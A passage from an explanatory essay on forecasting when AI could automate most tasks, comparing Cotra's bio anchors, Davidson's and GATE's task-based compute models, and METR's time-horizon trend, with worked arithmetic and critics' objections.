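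That now looks late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra measured progress in effective compute, which counts a better training algorithm as if it were extra computation. She expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates for spending and chip prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and then slowed its trend, because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards general AI.

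If the goal was 12 powers of ten away in 2020, the effect on the date is easy to work out:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, but 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

The wrong growth rate therefore moves the date by about ten years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, if it made the estimate of training compute ten times too high, would move the date by only one or two years. Better data on algorithms would improve this kind of forecast more than further work on the list of tasks.

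Alexander also reviews Cotra's critics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new kind of AI to make them irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such AI had appeared by early 2026, but says Yudkowsky was right to argue for earlier dates. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as Alexander's current median.

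### Tasks without a total

A forecaster can also use a list of tasks without adding up the compute they take. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy ranks mental tasks by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. In his central case, training with 1e32 FLOP and 2020 algorithms would produce an AI that can do 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, and 1e36 FLOP would produce one that can do them all. Training an AI that can do every task would therefore take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that is already very useful.

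Davidson had little direct evidence for the size of that gap and considered anything from one to eight powers of ten possible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five powers of ten. A comparison based on brain size gives about two. A brain 10% larger seems to go with about five extra IQ points, so one ten times larger would gain about 120, though Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. If the hardest tasks need much longer training examples than the easy ones, the gap would be more than five powers of ten.

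The next step is to estimate how fast developers cross it. If effective compute grows by half a power of ten each year, four powers take eight years. AI that does some of the work can speed up the rest, though. If it automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which raises output by a factor of at least:

1 ÷ (1 − x)

Automating half the tasks therefore doubles output. If unlimited AI workers do that half, output rises to eight times the original under Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks hold production back. The formula is 1 ÷ (1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks automated. The same effect in research on chips and algorithms shortens the crossing. In his full model, the crossing takes about five years with his best guesses. When he varies all the inputs together, the median is three years, with one run in ten under ten months and one in ten over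 12 years.

*GATE* uses a similar structure but also gives each task a running cost. It ranks tasks from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(T ÷ C₀)

AI starts to do more than the 10% of tasks that *GATE* counts as already automated at C₀, which is about 3e30 FLOP by default. It can do every task at T, about 3e36 FLOP. Running an AI worker on task i takes at least 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year. The lowest requirement is based on an early program for reading printed characters, which used about a million FLOP per character.

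Suppose the largest training run starts at 5e25 FLOP in 2025 and grows steadily at either of the rates from Cotra's case. This gives the following path:

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks automated | Running cost of the hardest one (FLOP/s) | Year, growing 3.6-fold | Year, growing 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e30 | 10% | 2.5e8 | 2033 | 2029 |
| 3e33 | 55% | 2.8e12 | 2039 | 2032 |
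| 3e36 | 100% | 3.2e16 | 2044 | 2035 |

In the real model, automation raises income and therefore investment, so growth isn't steady. The model also lets developers make up for too little training by using more compute to run the AI. By default, an AI trained with a tenth of the compute that a task needs can still do the task if it uses 100 times as much compute to run, and this works until training compute is about 300 times too small. That could bring each date forward by two to five years.

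A forecaster can use the computing power needed to run AI on a task to work out how many workers a given amount of hardware could replace. By the table's figures, one H100 could do the work of about 350 people at the 55% point, while a single worker on the hardest task would need 32 of the chips, which cost about $1.3 million. *GATE* puts the world's capacity for running AI at the start of 2025 at 1e28 FLOP per year, enough for only 10,000 workers on the hardest task. An economy does all its tasks at once, so the computing power needed to run them adds up across its workers, even though it doesn't add up across the abilities of one person. But Davidson found that a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely delayed automation in his model, because by the time developers could train a system, they could usually run enough copies.

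### Where the requirements come from

Neither model bases its requirements on measurements of the tasks. *GATE* takes T from Cotra's report and the computing power needed to run the hardest task from Carlsmith's figure for the brain. All requirements between the two ends of the scale are interpolated. *GATE* allows T to be anywhere from 1e33 to 1e41, and at 3.6-fold growth a year that range alone spans 14 years.

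The single ranking is also doubtful. *GATE* assumes that tasks which need more training also need more computation to run, but walking controllers came long after chess machines and need far less computation. *GATE* acknowledges that it ignores the difference between manual and mental tasks, the supply of training data, and new tasks that appear as old ones disappear. Davidson's model also leaves out data and the delays between developing an AI and putting it to work.

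Critics disagree about which way the dates should move. Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report gives five arguments for later dates. John Crox, whose work Alexander describes, reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer growth figures, and its date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2030. The rerun changes how fast developers reach the requirements but doesn't test whether the requirements are right.

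### Ranking tasks by human working time

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks in human working time instead of FLOP. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length is the AI's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

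A forecaster can extrapolate this trend without estimating the brain's computing power. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would reach a month about ten months after the Mythos test, in early 2027. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. At that rate, 3.4 doublings would take about 14 months.

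The newest values are the least certain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure such long horizons, and it described its June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and Alexander notes that a model's horizon on real work may not exactly match its horizon on METR's graph.

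Ranking tasks by how long they take a person is reasonable for programming, but not across everything people do. A person folds a shirt in under a minute and recognises a friend in less than a second, so both would count as easy. Yet π0.7 needs 1e13 FLOP/s or more to control a robot's arms as they fold, and a forecaster can't infer from a 16-hour horizon in software when a robot will fold as reliably as a person.
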